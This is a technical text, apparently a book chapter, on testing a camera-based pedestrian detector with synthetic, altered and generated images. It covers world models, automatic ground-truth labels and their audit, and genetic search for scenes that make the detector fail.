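Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*, built a simple camera model. They started from rendered images with 16-bit floating-point brightness values, because an ordinary 8-bit image loses detail in very bright and very dark areas. They blurred the image, then added chromatic aberration and random noise. Next, they sorted the brightness values into 100 bins, set the brightest few per cent to pure white, spread the rest evenly over the 0 to 255 scale, and applied a gamma curve. Turning the brightest 2% white lost detail in the sky, which contains little of interest, but made pedestrians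 in the shade easier to see.

The harder part was to find the right amount of blur, noise and so on. Values that they estimated by hand from real images gave only a limited improvement. They then let an optimiser adjust the values in a loop:

1. The program applies the current camera settings to the synthetic images and trains a segmentation network on them.
2. It runs this network on real street images from Cityscapes and computes a score for every image, which gives a histogram of scores.
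3. It compares this histogram with that of a network trained on real Cityscapes images. The distance between them, called the earth mover's distance, measures how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.
4. The optimiser changes the settings to reduce the distance, and the loop starts again until further changes no longer help.

With the optimised settings, the network trained on synthetic images scored around 7% higher on real ones, which is good evidence that camera effects matter to a neural network. But the developer of the pedestrian detector does the reverse, training on real images and testing on synthetic ones, and the best settings for that may be different. The camera model also has no compression step, and its noise is equally strong in bright and dark areas, unlike noise from the random arrival of light.

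### Altering recorded images

A recorded image already contains a real street, real coats and the effects of a real camera. The tester can keep all that and change only the conditions. This works best where a simple formula describes the change, as it does for fog. If a surface at distance d has brightness J in clear air, its brightness in fog is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

Here t is the share of the surface's light that gets through the fog, A is the brightness of the fog, and β measures how dense the fog is. For a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. Suppose the child's coat has a brightness of 60 at 25 metres, the wall behind her has 100 at 30 metres, and the fog has 200. The formula gives 134 for the coat and 159 for the wall, so the contrast drops from 40 to 25. A filter that treated the whole image as if it were 25 metres away would leave a contrast of only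 19. Adding realistic fog therefore requires the distance of every pixel, which a single camera image does not contain. The distances have to be measured with a laser scanner (lidar) or estimated.

Rain is harder to simulate. Streaks are easy to add to an image, but real rain also wets the road, reflects headlights, leaves drops on the lens and makes people open umbrellas.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) was an early and influential use of this idea. It altered road images by changing their brightness, contrast and blur, adding fog and rain, and shifting, rotating and slanting them, then gave them to networks that had done well in a public steering competition. It assumed that the steering angle should stay about the same, so the altered images needed no new correct answers, and it found thousands of cases in which the angle did not. Because the method checks consistency, a network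 that steers equally badly before and after the change passes. For the pedestrian detector, altered images can keep their original labels as long as the alteration doesn't move or hide anyone.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected such alterations in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They ranked the 2,943 papers their search returned and went down the list until ten papers in a row added nothing new. They found 38 types of perturbation in 20 sources, including noise, blur, weather, colour changes, black patches and generative models.

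They excluded five types because the results often no longer showed a valid driving scene. These included two generative methods, as well as rotation and slanting, which *DeepTest* had used. They dropped a sixth, zoom blur, because it took 96 milliseconds per image, too slow for a simulator running at 30 images a second. Most of the others took less than 10 milliseconds. To set the strength, they increased each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just below that as the maximum, and divided the range into five steps.

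They tested the remaining 32 types on two networks, one for segmentation and a second that controls a simulated car's steering and speed. The second network drove ten roads at each of the five strengths, in two simulators. They used only 30 types for segmentation, because scaling or shifting an image would also have required changing its ground truth. The table shows selected results, averaged over the five strengths. The second column gives the average overlap between predicted and true areas.

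| Perturbation | Segmentation overlap | Drives completed, Udacity simulator | Drives completed, Donkey Car simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| JPEG artefacts | 0.59 | 66% | 98% |
| Defocus blur | 0.57 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

The most harmful effect depends on the system under test. Snow hardly affected segmentation but stopped 70% of the drives in one simulator, while a change of contrast was among the worst effects in the other simulator. Compression artefacts caused 17 failures in 50 Udacity drives, but in 16 of those the car ran out of time rather than leaving the road. The paper concludes that every category of perturbation exposes weaknesses, but some types did little. Zigzag lines, for example, caused no failed drives and left the segmentation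 overlap at 0.66, although the steering became less steady. This table therefore doesn't show which three perturbations matter most for the pedestrian detector, so the developer will have to run them all, which takes little compute.

The benchmark's images came from simulators, so they provide only indirect evidence of how the filters affect recordings. They do allow a comparison of filtered and rendered fog. On the same test scenes, segmentation overlap was 0.365 in simulator-rendered fog, much worse than the fog filter's average of 0.56 but better than the 0.29 at its strongest setting.

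### Reconstructing a recorded drive

An altered recording still shows the scene from the original camera position. Engineers can move the camera or the van if they first reconstruct the street in three dimensions from many images of the same drive.

A neural radiance field stores the scene in a neural network. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour and a density, which measures how strongly the point blocks light. To compute a pixel, the program takes samples along a ray from the camera and blends their colours. If three samples block 10%, 50% and 90% of the light, the first contributes 10% of the pixel's colour. The second contributes 50% of the remaining 90%, or 45%, and the third contributes 90% of the remaining 45%, or about 40%. The training program compares the resulting pixels with the recorded images and adjusts the network to make them match.

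Gaussian splatting uses the same blending rule but replaces the network with many soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. The program projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them. This is much faster than running a network at many points along each ray, and it can usually produce images in real time. Engineers fit a separate set of blobs to each moving object, such as a car or person. They can then shift the van by half a metre or let the test car drive slightly further to the left.

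The result can look very realistic, since the street, the light and many of the camera's characteristics come from a real recording. The method has trouble with anything the camera did not record. In the example, the recording car drove past the van on the road side, so there may be no image of the van's kerb side or of the wall directly behind it, where the child will appear. Waymo (2026) writes that splatting breaks down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, and NVIDIA describes reconstruction-based simulators as limited by the data captured. Both companies were presenting generative alternatives, but the limitation follows from the method itself.

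The light is also difficult to change. A reconstruction from an afternoon drive normally contains the afternoon's shadows, so setting the sun to 2° needs additional methods to separate the surfaces from the light. People are harder to reconstruct than vans because their arms and legs move while the car drives past, and a reconstruction from a few seconds of video may smear them. Reconstruction therefore suits tests that stay close to a recorded event, such as replaying a near miss with a pedestrian with the car ten centimetres further left or slightly faster.

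### Translating and generating images

Engineers can also use a neural network to make simulator images look like photographs. In the cycle-consistent method, one network turns simulator images into realistic ones and a second turns them back. A third network is trained to distinguish the translated images from real photographs, and the first is trained to produce images that the third classifies as real. Training also penalises differences between the original image and the result of both translations, which makes the first network less likely to change the scene. The method doesn't need pairs of simulator and real images of the same street.

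The penalty does not prevent all changes. A translator trained to imitate the style of Cityscapes tends to paint a Mercedes star at the bottom of the image, because the recording car's star is visible throughout that dataset. Hagn uses this example to explain that he rejected such methods for testing because the translated image no longer matches the ground truth, which makes an error hard to trace to its cause. The star is harmless for the pedestrian detector, but a translator that turns a litter bin into a person, or a half-hidden child into part of the wall, would produce a false failure or hide a real one.

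A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it in each of several steps. During training, the program mixes each picture with noise, for example 30% picture and 70% noise, and the model learns to predict the noise in the mixture. A text prompt, a depth map or a sketch of the road layout can guide every step, so the tester can ask for "a child in a grey coat behind a van at dusk" and specify where the van should be.

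This gives access to nearly any scene without 3D models, but only loose control over the result. The child may come out 70% visible instead of 50%, or look like a short adult. Small figures are a particular problem because most of these models work on a compressed version of the image, in which a block of perhaps 8 by 8 pixels shares one set of numbers. At 25 metres, the example child covers about a dozen such blocks.

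Generated images can still be useful for training. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) uses a GPT-6 model to construct scenes that target a detector's current weaknesses and a video generator to turn them into images. Its developers report that adding one generated frame for about every two real ones raised the detector's mean average precision on a public driving dataset from 39.8 to 46.0. This score combines missed and false detections over several confidence thresholds. A few wrong images do little harm in training because the others outweigh them, but in a test each wrong image produces a meaningless pass or failure.

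### Driving world models

A driving world model generates video step by step, based on the car's steering and speed. If the detector finds the child and the car brakes, the next images show the street as seen from the slowing car. This lets testers run the complete driving system inside the generated video, an approach called closed-loop testing.

The best-known example is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general model from its sister company Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large video collection, and Waymo adapted it to driving and to the output of its own cameras and lidar.

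Waymo describes three ways to control the model. An engineer can change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could have driven on instead of yielding. The engineer can also change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. The third way is to describe the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include snow on a tropical street, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The T-rex costume is interesting for the pedestrian detector because no row of the parameter table would have produced it and few 3D catalogues contain it.

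These are company claims. Waymo says the images stay realistic and consistent on routes that no car has driven, but its announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted. The underlying technology is also changing quickly. Google DeepMind unveiled Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor.

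Wayve, a British company, makes a stronger claim for its model GAIA-3. *自動運転AI評価を加速、150億パラメータの「GAIA-3」発表…英Wayve* (森脇, 2025), an article on the Japanese car site Response, reports that early studies found close agreement between simulated tests and real drives. It also mentions a government-funded project with the University of Warwick to examine whether such models are suitable for safety assessment. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a system that already feeds generated video to Xiaomi's driving software, and shows 45-second videos for seven cameras.

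*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, starts from a single camera image and generates two videos together, one showing what the camera would record and one showing a schematic map from above in which vehicles are coloured boxes. The map has a fixed scale, so the model can learn how vehicles move without dealing with perspective, texture and light. The map also helps make the car follow a given route. The program shifts and rotates the latest map as the car would move, and the model generates the camera video to match.

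On 200 clips from an NVIDIA dataset, the car in the generated videos was on average 3.8 metres from where it should have been, compared with 5.9 metres for the next best model. Part of the error may come from the measurement, because the team had to estimate the car's path from the video. Still, 3.8 metres is about the same as the four metres the example car has to spare when it brakes for the child.

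Seo and colleagues also had 25 people compare pairs of videos. The participants preferred BirdDreams in 57% of 375 comparisons and a version of NVIDIA's earlier model in 24%. In 9% of all comparisons, they preferred the earlier model and complained of impossible motion in BirdDreams, such as vehicles that teleported, passed through objects or vanished. In 27%, they preferred BirdDreams and complained of impossible motion in the earlier model. That is clear progress, but such defects would still ruin some tests. BirdDreams also produces images only 848 pixels wide. If the example camera records images 1,920 pixels wide, the child at 25 metres would be 7 pixels wide in BirdDreams instead of 16.

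Developers often judge world models by how closely the statistics of generated videos match those of real ones. Xiaomi, for example, reports the best result among comparable long-video generators on one such measure. A good score means that the videos look right on average, but a tester cannot tell from it whether a particular child is in the right place. Hagn found that the dataset with the better score on a related measure for single images produced a network that did worse on real images. For perception tests, it is more useful to compare what an object detector finds in generated and real video of the same scenes, as *ZYT-World* (2026) does. Its developers ran these tests on their own data and call the results diagnostic proxies.

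Independent evidence is scarce. The best comes from researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who did not build a world model. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether events happen as often in generated videos as in reality. The researchers took 200 recorded drives, gave each model up to two seconds of video, and had it generate 16 versions of the next six seconds. They then measured quantities such as the gap to the car in front, both in all 16 versions and in the real continuation.

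If a model reproduced the real odds, the real continuation would be like one more sample from the model, with a 2/17 (11.8%) chance of having the smallest or largest gap of all 17. Across the eleven models tested, the real outcome fell outside the range of all 16 generated versions in 28% to 61% of cases. In one case, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 videos. The researchers fixed their analysis before measuring the test clips, so they are less likely to have chosen the measurements that gave the most striking result.

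The eleven models in the study did not include BirdDreams or the models of Waymo, Wayve and Xiaomi, so these could be better. The study measured vehicles and the motion of the test car, but not pedestrians. Wrong probabilities of events matter if someone runs a world model for a million miles and counts how often a child steps into the road. They are not a serious problem for single test images, because the tester chooses the scene.

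### A choice for the pedestrian detector

The table compares the methods. The costs are rough and depend on hardware and image size.

| Method | Control over the scene | Realism | Cost | Can it show what nobody recorded? | Typical defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rasterisation | full | fair, weaker in indirect light | up to about a second per image, plus 3D models | yes, if someone has modelled it | repeated objects, clean surfaces, wrong shadows |
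| Path tracing | full | good light, but only as good as the 3D models | seconds to minutes per image, plus 3D models | yes, if someone has modelled it | grain or smoothed detail, repeated objects |
| Altered recordings | weather, light and camera effects only | high for the street, mixed for the added effect | milliseconds per image | new conditions, no new scenes | fog that ignores distance, rain on dry roads |
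| Reconstruction | camera and separately fitted objects | high near the recorded route | fitting for every drive, then usually real time | small variations of a recorded scene | blur and holes off the route, fixed shadows |
| Translation and diffusion | partial, since layout and text guide only loosely | often high at first glance | seconds per image on a strong graphics card | yes | added or missing objects, distorted small figures |
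| Driving world models | partial: steering, layout and text | high, but can decline over time | high, large graphics cards | yes | vanishing objects, drift off the route, unrealistic odds |

For most of the eight scene parameters, rendering with a camera model seems the best choice. Distance, visible share and sun height need exact values, and only rendering provides all three. Path tracing is fast enough for the small test sets. At one minute per image, the 24 pairwise scenes take less than half an hour, and all 256 combinations of distance, person, sun height and visible share take just over four hours. Only a search or a full grid with many thousands of images needs the faster rasteriser, and the developer can then path-trace the scenes in which the detector failed or its score was close to 0.5.

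Raindrops, dirt and condensation on the lens are better added to existing recordings, because the people and streets are real and the effect lies over the whole image. Reconstruction is worth the effort for streets where the developer has recorded a critical event. World models and diffusion models are most useful for finding what is missing from the parameter list. If the detector overlooks a person in a T-rex costume in a generated video, the developer can check by eye that the person is there, add costumes to the "person" parameter, and build the scene in the renderer, where the distance and the light are known exactly.

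## Obtain the ground truth automatically and check it

The pass rule for the pedestrian detector compares the detected boxes with the true ones, so every test image needs a list of the people in it, with each person's position, distance and visible fraction. A renderer can compute this list from the same scene description it uses to draw the image. The list is exact, but it follows the definitions the simulator's developers chose, which may not suit a braking test.

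### From the scene to the labels

In the scene description, each object has a number, and all of its surfaces carry that number. Suppose the child is 7, the van 12 and the shop window 31. The program then works in five steps:

1. It renders the colour image.
2. It renders the scene again from the same camera, without light or colour. Into each pixel it writes the number of the nearest surface, which gives an ID map, and the distance to that surface along the camera's viewing direction, which gives a depth map.
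3. A lookup table turns numbers into classes, so 7 becomes "person" and 12 becomes "van". The result is a class mask.
4. For the child's box, the program finds the first and last column and row that contain a 7. If these are columns 1,012 and 1,027 and rows 553 and 596, the box is 16 pixels wide and 44 high.
5. The depth map gives a distance of 25 metres. The box's centre lies 60 pixels to the right of the image centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is 60 × 25 / 1,000 = 1.5 metres on the street, so the child is in the zone where the detector has to find her.

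If the camera model applies lens distortion to the image, the program has to distort the ID map in the same way, or the labels no longer line up with the picture. It must not blend neighbouring pixels of the map, because the average of IDs 7 and 31 is 19, which may be the ID of an unrelated object.

### How much of the child the camera sees

The test rule counts a person only if at least half of the body is visible. To compute this share, the program makes two ID maps, one of the complete scene and one of the child alone. The visible share is the number of pixels with the child's ID, 7, in the map of the complete scene divided by the number in the map of the child alone.

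Suppose the child alone covers 440 of the 704 pixels in her box. The van leaves 190 of them visible, a share of 190 / 440 = 43%, so the image does not count. By the next image, she has walked 5 centimetres further out, which is two pixel columns at this distance. If each column adds 35 pixels, 260 are now visible, or 59%, and the image counts. (This ignores the car's own movement.) A single column changes the visible share by about eight percentage points, so it is worth rendering the ID maps at several times the camera's resolution.

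The map of the child alone should also extend beyond the edge of the camera image. Otherwise, a child cut in half by the image border gets a visible share of 100%, because both maps are missing the same pixels. In SMIRK's tests, people at the image edge accounted for most of the misses, so this mistake would affect an important group.

Pixel counts give the same weight to a coat sleeve as to a face. *PanoPed* (2026), a dataset for tracking pedestrians in panoramic video, instead measures how much of the person's mask appears around the body joints, and rounds the result to the five levels used for its real annotations. It keeps this number separate from human ratings of how clearly a person can be recognised. The distinction matters in fog and at dusk, because an unobstructed child has a visible share of 100% even if nobody could make her out.

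### What labelling used to cost

Ten years ago, extracting labels from a renderer was new enough to publish as research. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) captured 24,966 images from the game Grand Theft Auto V without access to its source code. They placed a program between the game and the graphics hardware to record the drawing commands, then rendered each image again so that each pixel stored the identity of the surface it showed. A person clicked on a patch and chose its class, and the software copied that class to the same surface in all other images.

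The labelling took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per image, and covered 98.3% of the pixels. Labelling by hand took 60 minutes per image for CamVid, an older street dataset, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes. The 7 seconds exclude about 30 seconds of computing per image. These times are for outlining every object, whereas a pedestrian detector needs only boxes, which people draw much faster.

Current simulators don't need such workarounds. *Synthetic Datasets as a Key to Automated Driving Functions*, an article by the simulator vendor IPG Automotive, describes a workflow in which the user selects the labels, including boxes and masks, before the simulation runs. The only manual work left is giving each 3D model the right class.

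### Exact labels that are wrong for the test

A renderer will draw a box even around a child 200 metres away, who covers about 6 by 2 pixels. *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (Liao, Acuna et al., 2024) reports that Synscapes, a rendered street dataset, contains perfect labels that human annotators would not produce for distant, cut-off and heavily hidden objects. If a test counts all of these objects, the detector's miss rate rises even though nothing on the road has changed.

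Several things in the example street need an explicit decision:

- **Reflections.** If the shop window reflects the child, the ID map contains only the window's number. A box around the reflection then counts as a false detection.
- **Posters.** The runner on the bus shelter belongs to the shelter. That suits the braking test, because nobody is there.
- **Glass.** A human can see the child's head through the van's windows, but an ID map that stores the nearest surface contains only the van. The visible share comes out too low, and the image may drop out of the test.
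- **Carried objects.** An umbrella is usually a separate 3D model. If it is a metre wide, a box around child and umbrella might measure 40 by 52 pixels. Its overlap with the child's own box of 16 by 44 is 0.34, so a detector that includes the umbrella fails.

Ground truth from a single simulator can also be contradictory, for example about glass. *Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) uses CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. By default, CARLA's depth images leave out transparent objects, while its simulated lidar stops at the first surface, glass or not. Some of its vehicle bounding boxes had the wrong size, and vehicles built into the maps had no boxes, so detecting one of those vehicles would have counted as a false detection.

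Human annotators also follow rules, and these differ between datasets. Liao and colleagues report that nuImages annotators estimated the hidden parts of an object, while Waymo annotators drew boxes around only the visible pixels. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) shows that Waymo and nuImages put a cyclist and the bicycle in one box, while Cityscapes has a box for each.

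A network learns these habits, which can produce false failures. Suppose the example detector was trained on boxes that cover only the visible part of an object, and the van hides the right half of the child. The detector should then draw a box 8 columns wide. If the simulator's box covers the whole child, 16 columns, the overlap is 8 / 16 = 0.5, which just passes. If the detector's box is one column narrower, the overlap is 0.44 and the image fails, although the detector has found the child and the car would brake. The program has both ID maps, so it can just as easily compute the box from the visible pixels.

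Marcus and colleagues measured how much box style can affect a detector's score for cars in lidar data. They trained a detector on KITTI, the public road dataset, and tested it on CARLA scenes. A detection counted only if its 3D box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. With the simulator's boxes, the detector's average precision on objects of moderate difficulty was 43.9. When the team shrank the boxes to imitate the tighter ones that people draw, the score rose to 68.3 on the same lidar data. For 2D boxes in the image, it rose only from 84.3 to 86.4. The detector had therefore found most of the cars even before the change, and its 3D score was low because its box edges didn't match the simulator's. Part of the gain may reflect real size differences between KITTI's cars and CARLA's, which the team could not separate from labelling habits.

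For a camera-based pedestrian detector, the small change in the 2D boxes is probably the better guide, except for small or half-hidden people. The direction of the error also varies. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), which uses simulated copies of real roadside sites, found that its simulated boxes were smaller than human-labeled ones. Testers should therefore compare box sizes with human labels before making any corrections.

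### When the annotators were wrong

Copying every habit of the human annotators would be a mistake. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had several people relabel four datasets. In a sample of images, the original labels had missed 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI, though the KITTI figure includes regions that its annotators had deliberately left unlabelled. Among objects at least 40 pixels in size whose class was clear, the relabelling added only 2.4% to KITTI's original labels.

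The team also tested detectors against both sets of labels. YOLOv8-L, a common detector trained on the original KITTI labels, scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Rendered ground truth is complete in much the same way as the new labels, so a similar drop in a synthetic test doesn't necessarily mean the images look unrealistic.

Whether such a miss is a false failure depends on the car's task. The test rule excludes a person 150 metres away because he does not matter to the example car. Missing a half-hidden child at 20 metres is a real failure even if the annotators regularly skipped children like her, and in that case the training labels are a likely cause. It therefore makes sense to use the car's braking need to decide which people count, and to follow the annotators only on details such as whether a box includes an umbrella.

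Software can convert labels from one style to another, but the results are mixed. Liao and colleagues used SAM, a general network for outlining objects, to redraw boxes for training data. The detector trained on these boxes scored about 38, compared with 41.3 without conversion. Their own method, which learns the target dataset's style, improved detectors by 1.9 points on average. Written rules are safer for a test, because a learned converter learns from the same annotations as the detector and may delete the half-hidden child from the ground truth.

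### Labels for generated and translated images

A renderer produces the image and the label from the same geometry, whereas a generative model usually takes the label as an input. The tester supplies a box or a layout sketch, and the model produces an image that should match it but may not. The model may leave out a labelled child, place her half a metre too far left, or add a second child who is not in the label. *Diffusion Dataset Generation* (2023) describes a model that generates a pedestrian image and its boxes together. This removes the need for a layout, but the boxes can still be wrong because they are also a network's output.

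Translated images start with exact labels, which a translator can spoil by changing the scene. Altered recordings keep their human labels, including the gaps.

Even a small label error rate can cause most of the measured failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator leaves the child out of 3% of 10,000 images and the detector misses 1% of the children who are there. The 300 images without a child all count as misses, along with 97 real misses among the other 9,700. The measured miss rate is about 4%, four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the recorded misses are label errors.

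### Checks and their errors

A second network can check whether each image contains the labelled person. It should have a different design and different training data from the detector under test, because otherwise both may miss the same child. Suppose it misses 5% of the children and never detects one who isn't there. Among the 10,000 images, it flags the 300 empty ones and 485 good ones. A person can check these 785 in about 13 hours at a minute each. Deleting all 785 automatically would be much worse, because the 485 good images are likely to be among the hardest in the test.

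Such networks are weaker at finding people whom the labels omit. Penquitt and colleagues used a strong detector to look for errors in the original Cityscapes labels. Reviewing every detection without a matching label would have uncovered 99.6% of the errors, but only 1.5% of the reviewed detections would have pointed to one. At the best confidence threshold, 28% of the flagged detections pointed to real errors, and they caught 44% of all the errors. These were human labelling errors, so the figures may differ for labels from a generator, but the labels can still be wrong when a second network flags no errors.

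**Human inspectors** are the usual reference, and they make mistakes too. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators mark objects in three passes over each image, and the new labels still missed 3.8% of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI. People also tend to accept a suggested class. Suggesting a class raised its average share of the votes by 6 percentage points in Cityscapes and by 17 for kitchen objects in another dataset, but had no such effect in KITTI. Inspectors should therefore mark the people in an image before they see its label.

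**Checking consistency across frames** works only for video. At 25 metres, a child walking at 1.5 metres per second moves about two pixels between images, so a jump of 20 pixels points to an error. The check raises false alarms when someone steps behind a van, and it cannot detect an error that is the same in every frame, such as a box that is always too wide.

For rendered scenes, a program can also easily list every number in the ID map that has no class or box. This check would have exposed CARLA's unlabelled parked cars.

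### How many labels to inspect

Label errors in rendered images usually come from a particular 3D model or piece of code, so they repeat. If the van's windows cause an error in one scene, they cause it in every similar scene. The most useful check is therefore to inspect at least one image for each 3D model and each value in the parameter table. A generator can make an error in any single image, so a random sample is the right way to check its output.

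The formulas for test miles also give the size of this sample. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen labels the inspectors must check to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given limit, depending on how many errors they find.

| Errors found | Labels to inspect, limit 1% | Labels to inspect, limit 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
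| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. Extending the sample after each error until the result is acceptable makes the stated confidence too high. With one error in 300 labels, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.6%.

A workable audit for the 10,000 generated images looks like this:

1. Write down what counts as a wrong label, such as a missing person, a wrong class, or a visible share on the wrong side of 50%.
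2. Sort the images into those the detector passed, those it failed, and those the rule excluded. A wrong label can hide a failure in the passed and excluded groups.
3. Inspect every failure, and a random sample from each of the other groups.
4. Mix in some labels with deliberate errors to see how many the inspectors catch. If they catch 90%, a sample of 300 has to grow to about 330.
5. If errors share a cause, fix it and draw a new sample.

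In the example, the detector fails on 397 images. Inspecting them takes less than seven hours and shows that 300 contain no child, which leaves 97 real misses. The other 9,603 images passed (the rule excluded none here). If the inspectors find no wrong label in 300 of them, up to 1% of the passes, or about 96 images, could still be misses. The miss rate on this image set is therefore between 1% and 2%. Lowering that 1% limit to 0.1% would narrow the range to between 1% and 1.1%, but would require inspecting 3,000 of the passed images, almost a third of them.

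## Search for scenes that the network gets wrong

Once every rendered image has a checked label, a program can test the pedestrian detector on its own and use each result to choose the next scene. This makes testing an optimisation problem. Let s be a list of scene parameters, such as 20 metres, sun at 2° and a grey coat, and let S be the set of allowed scenes, which are those that can occur inside the driving domain. The renderer turns s into an image R(s). The margin m is a number that is negative if the detector fails on that image and positive if it passes. The task is to find

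the s in S for which m(R(s)) is smallest.

Most of the work lies in choosing m and in deciding how to get from one scene to the next.

### A number that shows how close a pass was

The program turns the pass rule into a margin. For each "person" box, it takes the smaller of score and overlap. It then subtracts 0.5, the limit for both, from the highest of these values. If the best box has a score of 0.66 and an overlap of 0.58, the margin is 0.08, a narrow pass. If it has a score of 0.35 and an overlap of 0.60, the margin is −0.15, a fail.

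A pass or fail alone would not show the optimiser which changes bring a scene closer to failure. Suppose the detector's score is 0.91 with the sun at 45°, 0.83 at 15°, 0.70 at 2°, and 0.57 at 3° below the horizon. All four scenes pass, but their margins above the 0.50 threshold shrink from 0.41 to 0.33, 0.20 and 0.07, so lowering the sun a little more will probably produce a miss. If 0.1% of the allowed scenes cause failures, an optimiser that receives only passes and fails will get about a thousand passes before its first failure, and until then it will do no better than random sampling.

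An optimiser also exploits weaknesses in the rule. An error of a few pixels can change the overlap substantially for small figures, so a search with the margin above would soon collect distant children whom the detector had found but boxed slightly wrong. It is better for the search to accept any box with an overlap of at least 0.3 and use its score alone, and to look for badly placed boxes separately. The margins below are computed this way.

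Other errors need other margins. For the man pushing a bicycle, the margin is the score for "person" minus the highest score for any other class, so 0.55 for "person" and 0.40 for "cyclist" give 0.15. For false detections, the program renders streets without people and tries to raise the highest "person" score. It has to read the network's boxes before the detection software deletes those with low scores, because otherwise a poster with a score of 0.2 looks the same as a blank wall. If only a run of ten misses matters, the program renders ten successive images and uses the highest of the ten scores, because one good detection ends the run. Each test then takes ten times as much computation.

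Scores can also get stuck near 1. Many networks compute a raw value x and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Raw values of 7 and 9 give scores of 0.9991 and 0.9999, which are hard to tell apart with any noise. The program can use x instead, which changes the limit from 0.5 to 0.

Some testers use signals from inside the network. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, with an evolutionary search in a simulator. They tried guiding the search by the obstacles that Apollo failed to detect and by neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's units the tests have activated. Measuring neuron coverage took so long that they had to slow the simulator to a fifth of normal speed. Coverage is also only loosely connected to errors,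 since activating a new unit need not cause one. The search exposed weaknesses in perception that led to collisions in Apollo 7.0. For the pedestrian detector, the score of the missed person takes less computation and is more directly related to detection errors.

### Ten images of a genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a small set of scenes, called the population, and improves it over several rounds, called generations. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes the operations in each round. Selection picks the scenes with the best fitness, crossover combines the parameters of two scenes to make new scenes, and mutation makes small random changes.

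The table shows three generations with a population of four (all numbers are illustrative). In each generation, the program takes the two scenes with the lowest margins as parents, makes two new scenes from them, and keeps the best four of the six.

| Scene | Origin | Distance | Sun height | Visible share | Coat | Score | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | random | 35 m | 45° | 100% | red | 0.93 | 0.43 |
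| B | random | 20 m | 15° | 65% | grey | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| C | random | 12 m | 2° | 80% | black | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| D | random | 50 m | 15° | 100% | patterned | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| E | generation 1, from B and C | 20 m | 2° | 65% | black | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| F | generation 1, from B and C | 24 m | 15° | 80% | grey | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| G | generation 2, from E and F | 24 m | 2° | 65% | grey | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| H | generation 2, from E and F | 20 m | 15° | 70% | black | 0.79 | 0.29 |
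| I | generation 3, from G and E | 20 m | 2° | 55% | grey | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| J | generation 3, from G and E | 24 m | −3° | 65% | black | 0.53 | 0.03 |

In generation 1, scene E gets its distance and visible share from B and its sun height and coat from C. Scene F gets its distance and visible share from C and its sun height and coat from B, and a mutation changes its distance from 12 to 24 metres. E and F replace A and D. In generation 2, G combines E's low sun and visible share with F's distance and grey coat, and its margin drops to 0.05. H brings no improvement, and the program discards it along with C. In generation 3, scene I inherits everything from its parents except the visible share, which a mutation lowers from 65% to 55%, and the detector misses the child in this scene.

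The search needed ten images for this. The four images in its final population, I, J, G and E, all show a child in a dark coat, at most about two thirds visible, 20 to 24 metres away, with the sun near or below the horizon. More generations would mostly produce similar scenes. If the detector also overlooks wheelchair users in front of a hedge at noon, continuing from this population is unlikely to reveal this.

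Genetic search suits the example because it handles categories such as coats as easily as numbers, and it needs only the detector's output. It uses many images, so each should take little compute to generate. Real runs are much larger than this one, with perhaps a dozen scenes per generation and a hundred generations.

There are many variants. In an evolution strategy of the "plus" type, old and new scenes compete for places, as in the table. In the "comma" type, only new scenes survive, which makes it easier to leave a region but can lose the best scene. Particle swarm optimisation has no parents. Each scene has a velocity, and the program updates it from the scene's own best position so far and the best position of the whole swarm:

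new velocity = w·V + c₁r₁·(own best − P) + c₂r₂·(swarm best − P).

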